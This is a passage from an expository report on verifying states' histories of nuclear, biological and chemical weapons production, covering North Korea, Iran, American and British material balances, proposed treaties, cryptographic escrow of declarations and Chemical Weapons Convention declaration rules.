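The reactor's fuel was another record of its past operation. If the rods had been there since 1986, those near the centre should have shown about eight years of use by 1994. If North Korea had secretly replaced the fuel during a shutdown in 1989, they would have shown about five. The IAEA wanted to set aside a few hundred rods from known positions and measure them. In May and June 1994 North Korea unloaded the roughly 8,000 rods so quickly, and mixed them so thoroughly, that inspectors could no longer tell where each had been. Without those positions,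 measurements of the rods were much less useful as evidence.

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and new reactors. North Korea did not have to settle the questions about its 1992 declaration until the first of those reactors was well advanced. This was a sensible trade if stopping further plutonium production mattered more than establishing how much North Korea had already made, and the freeze held for eight years. But the agreement collapsed after 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and inspectors never got access to the waste.

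### The records of 2008

North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The following year, in talks with the United States and four other countries, it promised a "complete and correct" declaration of its nuclear programmes. On 8 May 2008 it gave an American delegation operating records from the Yongbyon reactor and reprocessing plant, beginning in 1986. The Washington Times (2008) put the total at 18,822 pages and quoted the head of the delegation, Sung Kim, as saying they "appear to be a complete set".

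The Arms Control Association's *NK Delivers Plutonium Documentation* describes them as daily logs, production notes and receipts. A reactor like this one makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt of heat that it sustains for a day. At about 25 megawatts for 270 days a year, its annual output comes to:

25 × 270 × 0.9 ≈ 6,100 grams

This agrees with the usual estimate of about 6 kilograms a year. The calculation is only as accurate as the logs. If a tenth of the operating days were missing from them, another 6 kilograms would go uncounted over ten years, about as much as one American scientist thought North Korea had used in its 2006 test.

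The reprocessing records could then show how much of this plutonium North Korea had extracted. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who had visited Yongbyon, thought inspectors could be highly confident of the total if North Korea cooperated. They would need to analyse the waste and measure how much plutonium had stuck inside the plant's equipment.

In late 2007, North Korea talked of declaring about 30 kilograms of separated plutonium, and in June 2008 it reportedly declared 37. American estimates ranged from 35 to 40 kilograms at the low end to 50 or 60 at the high end. If the true figure was 50, the declaration left out 13 kilograms, enough for about two bombs.

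In its *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008), the U.S. Department of State expected the records to cover "all three reprocessing campaigns". Two of these were presumably the campaigns of 2003 and 2005, after the freeze ended. If so, the records covered only one campaign from before 1992, and North Korea was still giving the account that the IAEA's samples had contradicted 16 years earlier.

#### Traces on the paper

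According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, American officials found traces of highly enriched uranium on the documents. North Korea said at the time that it had no programme to make such uranium. The traces suggested that someone had handled or stored the papers near highly enriched uranium, but could not show where the uranium came from or how much there was. A year earlier, American scientists had found enriched uranium on aluminium tubing that North Korea supplied to prove its innocence, but some analysts pointed out that the tubing might have been contaminated before it reached North Korea.

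In November 2010 North Korea showed Hecker a hall that he estimated held 2,000 centrifuges for enriching uranium. North Korea claimed to have built and started the plant in less than 20 months. American intelligence judged that it could not have done so without earlier work or foreign help. This made the suspicion raised by the papers more plausible, although North Korea said the new plant made only reactor fuel.

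#### Why the checking stopped

The United States wanted to take samples, visit undeclared sites and interview staff. North Korea objected to the sampling and to visits to undeclared sites, and argued that it had agreed to supply a declaration, with verification to come later. It stopped disabling its plants in August 2008 because the United States had not yet removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism.

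In October the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, returned from Pyongyang with a partly verbal agreement. The State Department said the agreement allowed samples to leave the country, and the United States took North Korea off the list. North Korea then said it had never agreed to sampling. The six countries failed to settle the matter in December, and in April 2009 North Korea expelled the inspectors. Later that year it said it had reprocessed the fuel rods still at Yongbyon.

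North Korea had an obvious reason to prefer handing over records to allowing sampling, because it had seen in 1992 how much laboratories could learn from a swab. The dispute also shows the drawback of rewarding a state when it delivers records. Once the United States had removed North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, it had less to offer in return for the samples that inspectors would have needed to check those records.

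### Iran's past weapons work

The IAEA's questions about Iran's past concerned nuclear weapons research and small amounts of uranium that Iran might have used in that research. In July 2015, when Iran reached a nuclear deal with six world powers, it also agreed a timetable with the IAEA for answering these questions. That December the agency's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded the investigation. It found that Iran had an organisation suited to coordinating work on a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some work continued later without that coordination.

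The IAEA judged that Iran's work had gone no further than feasibility and scientific studies and learning some of the necessary skills, according to the extract in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*. It had no credible indications of such work after 2009, or of Iran diverting nuclear material to it. The agency's board then closed the matter.

On 31 January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took part of an archive on the weapons programme. Israel said it had about 55,000 pages and as many computer files. The Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented some of them on television on 30 April and said they described a plan to build five warheads. Iran said the documents were fake. The IAEA (2018) responded the next day by restating its 2015 findings.

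Iran's archive was in some ways the opposite of South Africa's. Iran had kept papers that nobody required it to keep, and had hidden them from the inspectors who were asking about their contents. The papers were potentially much more informative than Iran's written explanations to the IAEA in 2015. But they reached the agency through a government hostile to Iran, which could choose which pages to share, so inspectors needed their own evidence.

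IAEA inspectors looked for uranium in the soil and on the walls of four places that Iran had never declared. In 2019 and 2020 they visited three of these, Turquzabad, Varamin and Marivan. The IAEA (2025) reported that uranium particles found at all three were "of anthropogenic origin", meaning that they came from human processing, not natural rock. The fourth place, Lavisan-Shian, had already been extensively cleared.

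The IAEA gave its overall judgement on 31 May 2025 in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), and the Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) quotes the main findings. The agency found that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear programme that lasted until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. It also found that Iran stored material or heavily contaminated equipment from this programme in a warehouse at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018. Inspectors therefore sampled the warehouse only after Iran had emptied it.

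The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) points out that the IAEA had for the first time linked the four sites to nuclear material missing in Iran. The agency had previously treated the contamination at each site as a separate question, but its report connected all four to a single gap in Iran's nuclear accounts.

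Iran answered that its security services had found signs of sabotage and that someone had deliberately contaminated the places. That explanation is less convincing for three places, two of which had been part of the weapons programme according to the IAEA, than it might be for a few particles in one building. Iran also offered it years after the agency first asked. But particles cannot show how much uranium was once there, so the IAEA could say that Iran's declarations were incomplete but could not give the correct figure.

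The 2015 and 2025 findings can both be correct, despite appearing to conflict, because the IAEA uses "diversion" for the removal of declared material, and the material in the 2025 report was undeclared. Governments were still wrong to read the 2015 report as a complete account, because the agency had closed its inquiry before taking samples at any of these three places.

### Iran after the attacks of 2025 and 2026

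In June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran was not complying with its inspection agreement. On 12 June Iran told the agency about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day and the visit never took place. The United States joined the attack, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

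Iran has not let inspectors into the sites since they were bombed. Inspectors have also lost track of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. The IAEA would normally verify such material every month, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The stock contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. At 25 kilograms a bomb, this is consistent with the estimate by the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

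The agency had known the size of this stock from its own inspections, so this problem differs from the dispute over Iran's past. Inspectors normally use seals, cameras and repeated measurements to keep a verified figure current from one visit to the next. After a long enough gap, they have to find the material and measure it again.

The bombing may have made it impossible to account exactly for Iran's uranium. In a material balance, an air strike has much the same effect as unilateral destruction, because it creates an entry for losses that no inspector observed. Suppose Iran returns 90 percent of the uranium and says that the rest lies under a collapsed tunnel. The missing tenth would contain about 26 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for one bomb, and inspectors might have to dig out the tunnel to check.

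The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. On 9 September, while fighting continued, the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral since 2006. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) attributed the referral to Iran's failure to cooperate over the uranium traces, so the dispute over its past nuclear work was still having consequences. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and either could veto sanctions.

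Iran's ambassador to the IAEA told the board that safe access to the bombed plants was "materially impossible", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical or safety reason prevented a visit. Their statement, in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), added that in the preceding three months Iran had given the agency no information about its declared plants and material. Even if rubble and unexploded bombs kept inspectors out, they don't explain why Iran sent no written report.

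Iran has a better argument about secrecy. In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was threatening its nuclear sites. It also complained that the United States was offering up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme, and asked the agency to keep what it learned confidential. If Iran declared where its surviving uranium is, an attacker could use that information to choose targets. There is no public evidence that anyone has used IAEA information this way, but Iran could reasonably worry about it anyway.

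The IAEA said in its report of 13 November 2026 that it still did not know where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats told Reuters that they believed the plant was in a tunnel network that the 2025 strikes had targeted (*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). Six days later, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station, which runs on low-enriched Russian fuel.

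### How the three cases compare

| | Cooperation | Surviving records | Independent physical evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Opened every site that inspectors asked to see, but withheld suppliers' names | Plant records from the mid-1970s; few weapons papers | Measured uranium, environmental samples and numbered weapon parts | The IAEA found the account consistent in 1993 |
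| North Korea | Refused access to two waste sites in 1993 and sampling in 2008 | 18,822 pages that nobody could check at the plants | Samples from 1992 that contradicted its declaration | Past plutonium production still in doubt |
| Iran | Partial until June 2025, very little since | An archive that Israel seized and Iran disputes | Uranium particles at three undeclared places | The IAEA found past declarations incomplete and cannot verify the present stock |

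Physical samples helped expose false accounts. A few swabs undermined North Korea's claim of a single reprocessing campaign, and particles showed that Iran had left out places where it had handled uranium. But inspectors could not determine total production from these results alone. They also needed operating records and a chance to check them against the plant. North Korea allowed sampling in 1992 and handed over its main records in 2008, but it never let inspectors check those records with new samples.

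South Africa let inspectors do both. Like Iraq, it had dismantled its weapons with no inspectors present. But the uranium remained after the bombs were melted down, so the IAEA could compare the amount in storage with the enrichment plant's output. Iraq had poured its nerve agent onto the ground, which left inspectors only soil to examine.

The IAEA was also more lenient with South Africa than UNSCOM was with Iraq. It accepted unnamed suppliers, missing records of natural uranium and the burning of weapons papers. Perricos acknowledged this, saying that "the more transparency we have, the more we can accept certain things". The approach was reasonable for a government that had already given up its bombs and was opening any building on request, but a government that had hidden a few kilograms of uranium elsewhere could have offered the same access to gain the same leniency.

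## Histories that states published without inspection since 1991

Since 1991 several governments have published histories of their weapons programmes. Unlike South Africa's nuclear account, these histories were not subject to foreign inspection. Some governments provided theirs on a form under the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States and Britain also reconstructed decades of nuclear accounts, though no treaty required it.

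### Form F and the Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, bans germ weapons but created no inspectorate. The Harvard Sussex Program, an academic project on chemical and biological weapons, attributes this to inconclusive early debates about verification. Instead, the parties exchange yearly reports called confidence-building measures. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *History and operation of the confidence-building measures* (2022) traces them to the second review conference in 1986 and notes revisions at the third in 1991 and the seventh in 2011.

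The 1991 revision added Form F, in which each state must say whether it has had an offensive or defensive biological programme since 1 January 1946. If so, it gives the dates and summarises the work, including any production, testing, stockpiling and destruction. It does not have to give quantities, so readers cannot draw up a material balance.

The UN disarmament office's page *Confidence Building Measures* gives 15 April as the yearly deadline for reports. Every party can read the reports, but no international body checks them. Only about half of the parties send one in a typical recent year. A handful, including the United States, Britain, Canada, France and Russia, have admitted to having an offensive programme at some point since 1946.

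Russia's admission in 1992 was the most important. In its declaration, Russia acknowledged a Soviet offensive programme that ran from 1946 until March 1992, 17 years after the convention banned such work. But it denied that the Soviet Union had built up a stockpile, and it did not document what had happened to the plants and cultures. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the organisation that ran much of the programme behind a civilian front, moved to the United States the same year. He described the production of anthrax and smallpox by the tonne. An admission is more believable than a denial because it embarrasses the government that makes it, but a government can also admit to part of a programme to protect the rest.

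To find out more, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement with Russia in September 1992 that allowed each country to visit the others' biological sites. American and British experts went to non-military sites in Russia in 1993 and 1994, and Russian experts then toured sites in the United States and Britain. The statement also provided for visits to military laboratories, but the three governments never agreed on the rules, and the process lapsed in the mid-1990s. Russia's military laboratories stayed closed, though visits to them could have shown whether its return was complete. The United States has complained in its compliance reports ever since that Russia has not shown what it did with the weapons programme.

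Negotiators also tried to turn Form F into a binding duty. A late-1990s draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group, which was writing an inspection protocol for the convention, would have required every party to declare its past programmes. The negotiators had not settled on a cut-off date and left three in brackets:

- 17 June 1925, when governments signed the Geneva Protocol against the use of gas and germs in war
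- 1 January 1946, as in Form F
- 26 March 1975, when the convention took effect.

The choice of date would have determined which states had past programmes to declare. The 1925 date would have covered Japan's programme of the 1930s and 1940s. The 1975 date would have exempted the United States, which gave up its offensive programme in 1969, but not Russia. The United States rejected the whole protocol in 2001, and the negotiations collapsed.

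Governments returned to verification in December 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group had not agreed on an inspection system by the convention's fiftieth anniversary in March 2025. That September, Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. An AI system could compare a Form F return with published research or trade data, but there may be little left to compare it with if the programme was secret and ended decades ago.

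### The American plutonium account

Nuclear material is easier to account for than germs because it can't be grown from a sample. The United States published a history of its plutonium in February 1996, partly to encourage other countries to do the same. The US Department of Energy's *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944* (2012) updated the figures to September 2009. According to that report, the original compilers used paper records going back to the early 1940s and a computer database begun in the late 1960s.

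The table sets out both American balances beside a British one from 2000, in tonnes of plutonium.

| | United States, 1944–1994 | United States, 1944–2009 | Aldermaston, Britain, to March 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made or received | 111.4 | 111.7 | 16.83 |
| Recorded removals | 9.2 | 14.0 | 13.61 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 | +0.1 | none listed |
| Expected stock | 102.3 | 97.8 | 3.22 |
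| Stock held | 99.5 | 95.4 | 3.51 |
| Difference | 2.8 missing | 2.4 missing | 0.29 too much |

The American gap in 1994 was 2.5 percent of all the plutonium the country had made or received. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, that was enough plutonium for 350 bombs.

The US Department of Energy's *Plutonium Removals*, a chapter of the 1996 history, offers several innocent explanations for the gap. Plutonium sticks to pipes and glove boxes, where staff cannot measure it well. It also ends up in waste too varied to measure accurately, or on the floor after a spill. The department pointed out that 68 percent of the gap arose before the late 1960s, when instruments were cruder. The sites that handled the most plutonium also had the largest gaps, which the department took as a sign of measurement error. That inference is reasonable, but theft would also have been easiest to hide at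 the busiest sites. The department said that it and its contractors had always investigated each difference for theft, but outsiders could not check this.

The gap later fell from 2.8 to 2.4 tonnes because contractors recovered some of the missing plutonium during demolition. They found about 0.3 tonnes when they emptied and closed Rocky Flats, a plant in Colorado that made bomb parts, and another 0.1 tonnes at Hanford, a production site in Washington State.

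The department expects waste to explain much of the remainder. Rocky Flats had recorded about 330 kilograms of plutonium in the waste it sent to Idaho for burial from 1954 to 1970. A joint study by the two sites raised the figure to about 1,100 kilograms, because the instruments of the time had measured the containers' contents poorly. The estimate for 1966 alone rose from 32 kilograms to 153. The department had not yet entered the extra 769 kilograms in its national balance. Doing so would cut the gap to about 1.6 tonnes, enough for 200 bombs.

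The revision is plausible, but a government that had hidden plutonium would probably make the same one. Göttsche warns that a state could conceal plutonium by exaggerating its waste, and the government raised its estimate of waste after it knew how large the gap was. Outside estimates do not settle the question. The Institute for Policy Studies' *Plutonium Wastes from the US Nuclear Weapons Complex* calculated that the weapons plants had discarded about 12.7 tonnes by 2009, while the department's estimate of the plutonium in waste at that date was 9.7 tonnes. The 3-tonne difference is larger than the entire official gap.

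### The American uranium account

The United States took longer to publish its history of highly enriched uranium. It finished the report in January 2001 and released it in 2006, with some figures deleted, after five years of freedom-of-information requests and appeals. According to the US Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium*, the country held 740.7 tonnes in September 1996, containing 620.3 tonnes of uranium-235.

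The compilers had to reconstruct a programme that recorded hundreds of thousands of transactions in a typical year. Many records from before 1969, when the national accounting system first used computers, survived only as summaries. Some sites had no detailed records that distinguished highly enriched uranium from the less enriched uranium used in power stations, and others had blended the two without keeping usable records of it.

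The work showed that the government had understated its production of highly enriched uranium. It had announced a total of 994 tonnes in June 1994, but the correct figure was 1,045 tonnes. The US Department of Energy explained that the 1994 figure came from readily available reports, and that nobody had compared production with removals and stock at the time. For example, the announcement had left out uranium from the first enrichment machines at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and some of the less enriched material made there until 1954. A 51-tonne error in an official declaration would look like deception to a foreign inspector, but this one resulted from haste.

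The department's final account for uranium-235 balanced exactly, with both the calculated and actual inventories at 620.3 tonnes, because it counted 3.2 tonnes of missing uranium-235 as removed from the inventory. At the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms per bomb, the missing material is enough for 128 bombs.

The total also offsets losses at some sites against gains at others. The US Department of Energy reported that the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge was short by 1,017 kilograms, while the Savannah River site in South Carolina had 422 kilograms more than its books showed. A surplus at one site does not explain a shortage at another. Without the sites with gains, the shortage at government sites would be about 2 tonnes instead of the 1.6 tonnes in the total.

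The other half of the 3.2 tonnes went missing at private companies. The largest gap was 345 kilograms, at a plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, that made fuel for naval reactors. In 2010 American officials were still debating whether up to 300 kilograms had gone from there to Israel in the 1960s. They could not tell from the company's books. Another fuel company, Nuclear Fuels Services, was short by 325 kilograms, so a gap of this size was not in itself unusual.

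### Britain's surplus

Britain declared its military stocks in 1998. Hansard (2002), the record of debates in Parliament, lists them as 7.6 tonnes of plutonium and 21.9 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. Britain published its historical account of plutonium in April 2000.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* covers only plutonium that entered or left Aldermaston, the site in southern England where Britain makes the nuclear parts of its warheads. The auditors did not trace the plutonium from the reactors through reprocessing because the available records were not detailed enough. Sellafield, which separated the plutonium, had destroyed its early transfer documents but kept good annual accounts. Some of Aldermaston's own accounts were missing, so the auditors reconstructed them from orders to move material. The records did not show who sent 0.37 tonnes of the plutonium.

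Britain had 0.29 tonnes more plutonium than its records accounted for, enough for about 36 bombs. The ministry was confident in the modern measurement and blamed poor records from the 1950s and early 1960s. It called the result reasonable for such a long period.

A surplus can be a problem even though the extra plutonium is there for auditors to weigh. It shows that the records missed arrivals or overstated departures, and the errors may be larger than the surplus. If 500 kilograms had reached Aldermaston without any surviving paperwork, and someone had later secretly removed 210 kilograms, the auditors would have found the same surplus of 290 kilograms.

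Both countries' histories record an exchange between 1960 and 1979 in which Britain sent the United States plutonium for 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium. The British account puts the plutonium at 5.37 tonnes, and the American uranium history gives 5,366 kilograms. UNSCOM used this kind of outside confirmation for Iraq's missiles, but it is weaker here because the two allies cooperated on releasing the figures.

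Britain published a second account, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006). Its compilers had even more trouble with the records. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* (2010) quotes their complaints that many early records no longer existed, some surviving records did not give the enrichment, and auditors had to work out which units others were in. Britain urged other nuclear-armed states to start their own histories before more evidence disappeared. By 2010 none had followed the two countries in declaring its military stocks.

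### Why a few tonnes matter

The American and British gaps have little military importance while both countries keep their arsenals. A government with 95 tonnes of plutonium gains almost nothing by hiding another 2.4 tonnes. But if every nuclear-armed state agreed to disarm, a hidden 2.4 tonnes would be enough for up to 300 bombs when no other state had any. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, an independent group of experts from 17 countries, estimates that even a 1 percent error in the American or Russian account would equal hundreds of warheads.

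Better research can shrink these gaps but probably cannot close them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme* concluded that no nuclear-armed state could ever account for all its material "without possibility of error or doubt". The ministry still thought the exercise worthwhile because it could show that a declared stock was consistent with declared production and was a sign of good faith. But good faith is hard to judge when the same government writes the history, chooses what to delete and explains the gaps.

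### Whether a new treaty should cover old stocks

Governments have discussed a treaty to end the production of plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons since the 1990s. In March 1995 the Canadian ambassador Gerald Shannon proposed terms for negotiating one at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. The terms let any country raise the question of existing stocks but did not settle whether the treaty would cover them. Thirty years later the conference had produced no treaty. *Verifiable Declarations of Fissile Material Stocks* (Podvig, 2023) lists existing stocks among several issues that still divide governments.

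Pakistan has the most direct objection to a treaty that covers only future production. It believes India has more material, so a ban on new production would make India's lead permanent. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported in 2010 that Pakistan was blocking the talks for this reason. Countries without nuclear weapons also object, because they already accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while this treaty would let nuclear-armed states keep their existing material uninspected.

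Nuclear-armed states that want a narrower treaty can cite the American and British accounts. If two fairly open governments could not reconcile their own records, a treaty that required complete histories from every nuclear-armed state might never enter into force. A simple ban on production could start at once, and inspectors could check it mainly at enrichment and reprocessing plants.

But leaving old stocks out would also make a production ban harder to verify. *Addressing Disparities in a Non-Discriminatory Fissile Material Treaty* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), suggests that inspectors might have to reconsider what quantity counts as significant, and how fast they must detect it, in countries that already hold large stocks. Eight kilograms of plutonium could give a country its first bomb, but would hardly matter to one that already had thousands of kilograms.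 If inspectors found undeclared plutonium in a nuclear-armed state, its government could claim that it was made before the ban. Inspectors could test the claim by dating the plutonium, as the IAEA did in North Korea, but only if the state let them take a sample.

UNIDIR's *Deferred Verification* proposes a compromise in which states declare their stocks now and inspectors verify them later. Inspectors would not have to enter warhead stores while the weapons are still in service. But a dishonest government would have years to destroy the evidence, so the approach would work much better if states also had a duty to keep records.

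### Keeping the evidence

No treaty duty to declare or keep records applies to most military production. Glaser (2021), in *Preserving the Record*, proposed a framework for preserving the history of nuclear plants that operated without inspection, particularly their operating records. Reistad and colleagues add that the work is urgent because experienced staff are retiring and old equipment is being scrapped. They recommend scanning logbooks without damaging them and storing the originals in a secure, climate-controlled archive. Digital records need more attention because they become unreadable without ongoing maintenance. Little is known about what the nuclear-armed states do with their files.

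The International Panel on Fissile Materials wants governments to keep physical evidence as well:

- **Reactor parts.** States should not dismantle the key parts of production reactors until inspectors have methods for sampling them. Each nuclear-armed state could begin by offering one reactor for joint trials.
- **Depleted uranium.** Enrichment machinery retains no record of its total output, but the leftover uranium often sits beside the plant in cylinders for decades. The proportions of its isotopes can indicate whether the plant was making bomb material or reactor fuel.
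- **Waste.** States should not bury plutonium waste for good before inspectors have measured it.

By September 2009 the United States had sent waste containing 4.8 tonnes of plutonium to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a deep repository in New Mexico. It had offered to let the IAEA verify the plutonium going in, but the agency did not take up the offer. The American account depends heavily on estimates of waste, and inspectors can no longer reach much of that waste. The panel thought reopening the filled chambers might be impractical.

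### Sealed declarations

Preserving evidence does not help if a government refuses to declare anything. It may fear that a full list of its sites would help an enemy target them. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019), in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, proposed that a state make a complete declaration at the start but reveal the sensitive parts in stages. They applied the idea to North Korea.

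A simplified version uses the same kind of hash that Reistad and colleagues computed for the Norwegian reactor's file. Suppose a state has 40 nuclear sites:

1. It writes a separate entry for each site, with the location and the amount of material there. It adds a long random number to each entry so that nobody can work out the contents by guessing.
2. It computes a hash of each entry and hands over the 40 hashes. The other governments learn only that there are 40 entries.
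3. In the first year it opens five entries, by disclosing the text and the random numbers. The other governments recompute the hashes to confirm that the state has changed nothing, and inspectors visit the five sites.
4. It opens more entries as the talks progress, perhaps in return for the lifting of sanctions, until it has opened them all.

The state cannot secretly rewrite the entry for site 31 after learning what inspectors found at site 5, as Iraq rewrote its declarations to UNSCOM. If another government suspects that a site was not declared, the state can open that site's entry to prove it was listed from the start. If there is no such entry, the declaration was incomplete.

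The hashes cannot show that an entry was true when the state sealed it. A government could understate its plutonium in all 40 entries or leave out a forty-first site. It could also seal two versions of an entry and later open the one that suited it, so an agreement would have to require it to open every entry eventually. Philippe and colleagues therefore combine the scheme with inspections to test whether the declaration is correct and complete.

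Researchers have proposed similar methods for present holdings. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) covers baseline declarations of warheads, which most states are reluctant to make. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) adds a "Warhead Passport" and a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical technique that could let a state prove that its sealed entries add up to no more than a treaty limit without opening any of them. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) describes a version that needs no treaty. A government would promise to limit the number of missiles in its silos and seal a declaration, and a public random number generator would help choose which silos it must show to satellites as empty.

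A sealed declaration of past production would also preserve honest mistakes. If the United States had sealed its uranium history in June 1994, the entry it later had to open would have understated production by 51 tonnes. Any such scheme would need a way to file dated corrections beside the original, and other governments would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation for each correction.

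## The Chemical Weapons Convention's account of production since 1946

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they have. Governments began signing it in January 1993, it took effect on 29 April 1997, and it had 193 members by the end of 2024. Like Form F under the Biological Weapons Convention, it requires a history going back to 1 January 1946. But it also requires members to declare quantities, and it has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

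### The trial run in Wyoming

While diplomats in Geneva were still drafting the convention, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a memorandum to try out declarations and inspections on each other. US Secretary of State James Baker and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed it in Wyoming on 23 September 1989, only two years after the Soviet Union first admitted to having chemical weapons.

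In the first phase, that December, each country told the other the total weight of its stockpile, the types of agent in it, and the locations of its depots and production plants. The Soviet Union declared 40,000 tonnes. Experts from each side then visited some of the other's sites. The second phase required more detailed data, with inspections to check it, but it began only in 1994, after most governments had signed the convention, so it came too late to influence the text. American officials concluded that Russia's second set of data was incomplete, particularly on production plants and newer agents.

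In June 1990 the two countries also agreed to stop making chemical weapons, cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each and inspect each other's destruction. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) allowed the OPCW to limit its own inspections if it judged such a bilateral agreement good enough, though both countries would still have to send it full declarations. But the 1990 agreement never took effect, so the OPCW had to inspect both stockpiles itself.

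### What a new member must declare

A new member has 30 days to submit its declarations. OPCW's *Article III* lists what they must cover, and the convention's verification annex gives the details. In the annex, OPCW's *Destruction of Chemical Weapons Production Facilities and Its Verification* covers the plants, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the rules for stocks and transfers.

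| Subject | Period | What the state must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons it owns or has on its territory | Present holdings | Each depot's location, and an inventory by chemical, munition type, number and weight of fill |
| Weapons it sent to or received from another country | Since 1 January 1946 | Countries, dates, quantities and present location, for more than 1 tonne of a chemical in a year |
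| Plants that made agents or filled munitions | Since 1 January 1946 | Owners, location, each product, tonnes made, start and end dates, yearly capacity and present condition |
| Production equipment it sent or received | Since 1 January 1946 | The other party, the equipment, the date and, if known, what became of it |
| Laboratories and test sites mainly for weapons development | Since 1 January 1946 | Location, nature and general scope of the work |
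| Old weapons on its territory, made before 1946 | Present holdings | Available information on location, type, quantity and condition |

The entry on plants is the most demanding. It covers plants that no longer exist, so a government that demolished a nerve agent factory in 1960 still has to say what the factory made, how many tonnes, and how and when it was destroyed. It also covers plants the government never owned. Japan, for example, declared the plant where the cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, the nerve agent it released in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

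The Convention requires states to declare much less about development sites. They don't have to name the agents their scientists invented or report the quantities made in tests. They may not have to declare a laboratory that worked on weapons only part of the time, because the duty covers sites used "primarily" for development.

### What the history leaves out

Governments must also declare weapons from before the 1946 cut-off date that are still on their territory. OPCW (2025) reports that 19 states had declared 157,445 old chemical weapons by the end of 2024. If a member finds more, it has 180 days to report them.

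Separate rules cover weapons that one country abandoned in another. China has declared 153,677 weapons that Japan left in China, and Japan has declared 153,665. The figures are close partly because the two governments cooperate in digging the weapons up, so the match does not show how many remain buried.

States can also leave out weapons that they buried on their own territory before 1977, as long as the weapons remain buried, and any that they dumped at sea before 1985. Both practices were common. After 1945 the Allies sank large quantities of captured German gas munitions in the Baltic and nearby waters, and the United States was still sinking ships loaded with its own in 1970. Recovering these weapons could be more dangerous than leaving them. But the exceptions make a state's history harder to check, because the state could attribute missing weapons to a dump that it does not have to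 document.

Under another clause, a state that no longer has full information on transfers of weapons or production equipment between 1 January 1946 and 1 January 1970 must declare what it still has and explain why it cannot supply the rest. This is better than forcing officials to guess, since other governments can at least question the explanation. The plant declarations have no such clause, so a state must give the tonnage that a factory made in 1950 even if nobody can find the records.

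The convention also does not require states to declare weapons that they used or destroyed before joining, and this is a larger gap than any of the formal exceptions. Suppose a state declares that it made 5,000 tonnes of agent, sent 300 tonnes to an ally and has 3,200 tonnes left:

5,000 − 300 − 3,200 = 1,500 tonnes

The state may have used the other 1,500 tonnes in tests, burned them or dumped them at sea, but Article III does not require it to say which. The OPCW can therefore see a gap in the material balance but cannot call the declaration incomplete because of it. UNSCOM had demanded figures for testing and disposal from Iraq, and these were the most doubtful parts of Iraq's account. Leaving such figures out of the convention made it easier for the United States and Russia to comply, since both had kept poor records of decades of disposal.

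### Military and civilian records

Inspectors may examine any documents they consider relevant to their mission and interview staff with a government representative present. But no article of the convention requires a state to preserve its old military records, so a government does not breach the convention if it shreds its production logs from the 1960s before inspectors can see them.

The annex does let the OPCW preserve some evidence of its own. Inspectors may leave photographs, plans and other information in a sealed container at a site for later visits, and they and the host government each keep a copy of every photograph. These records describe a plant as inspectors found it, often decades after it stopped production.

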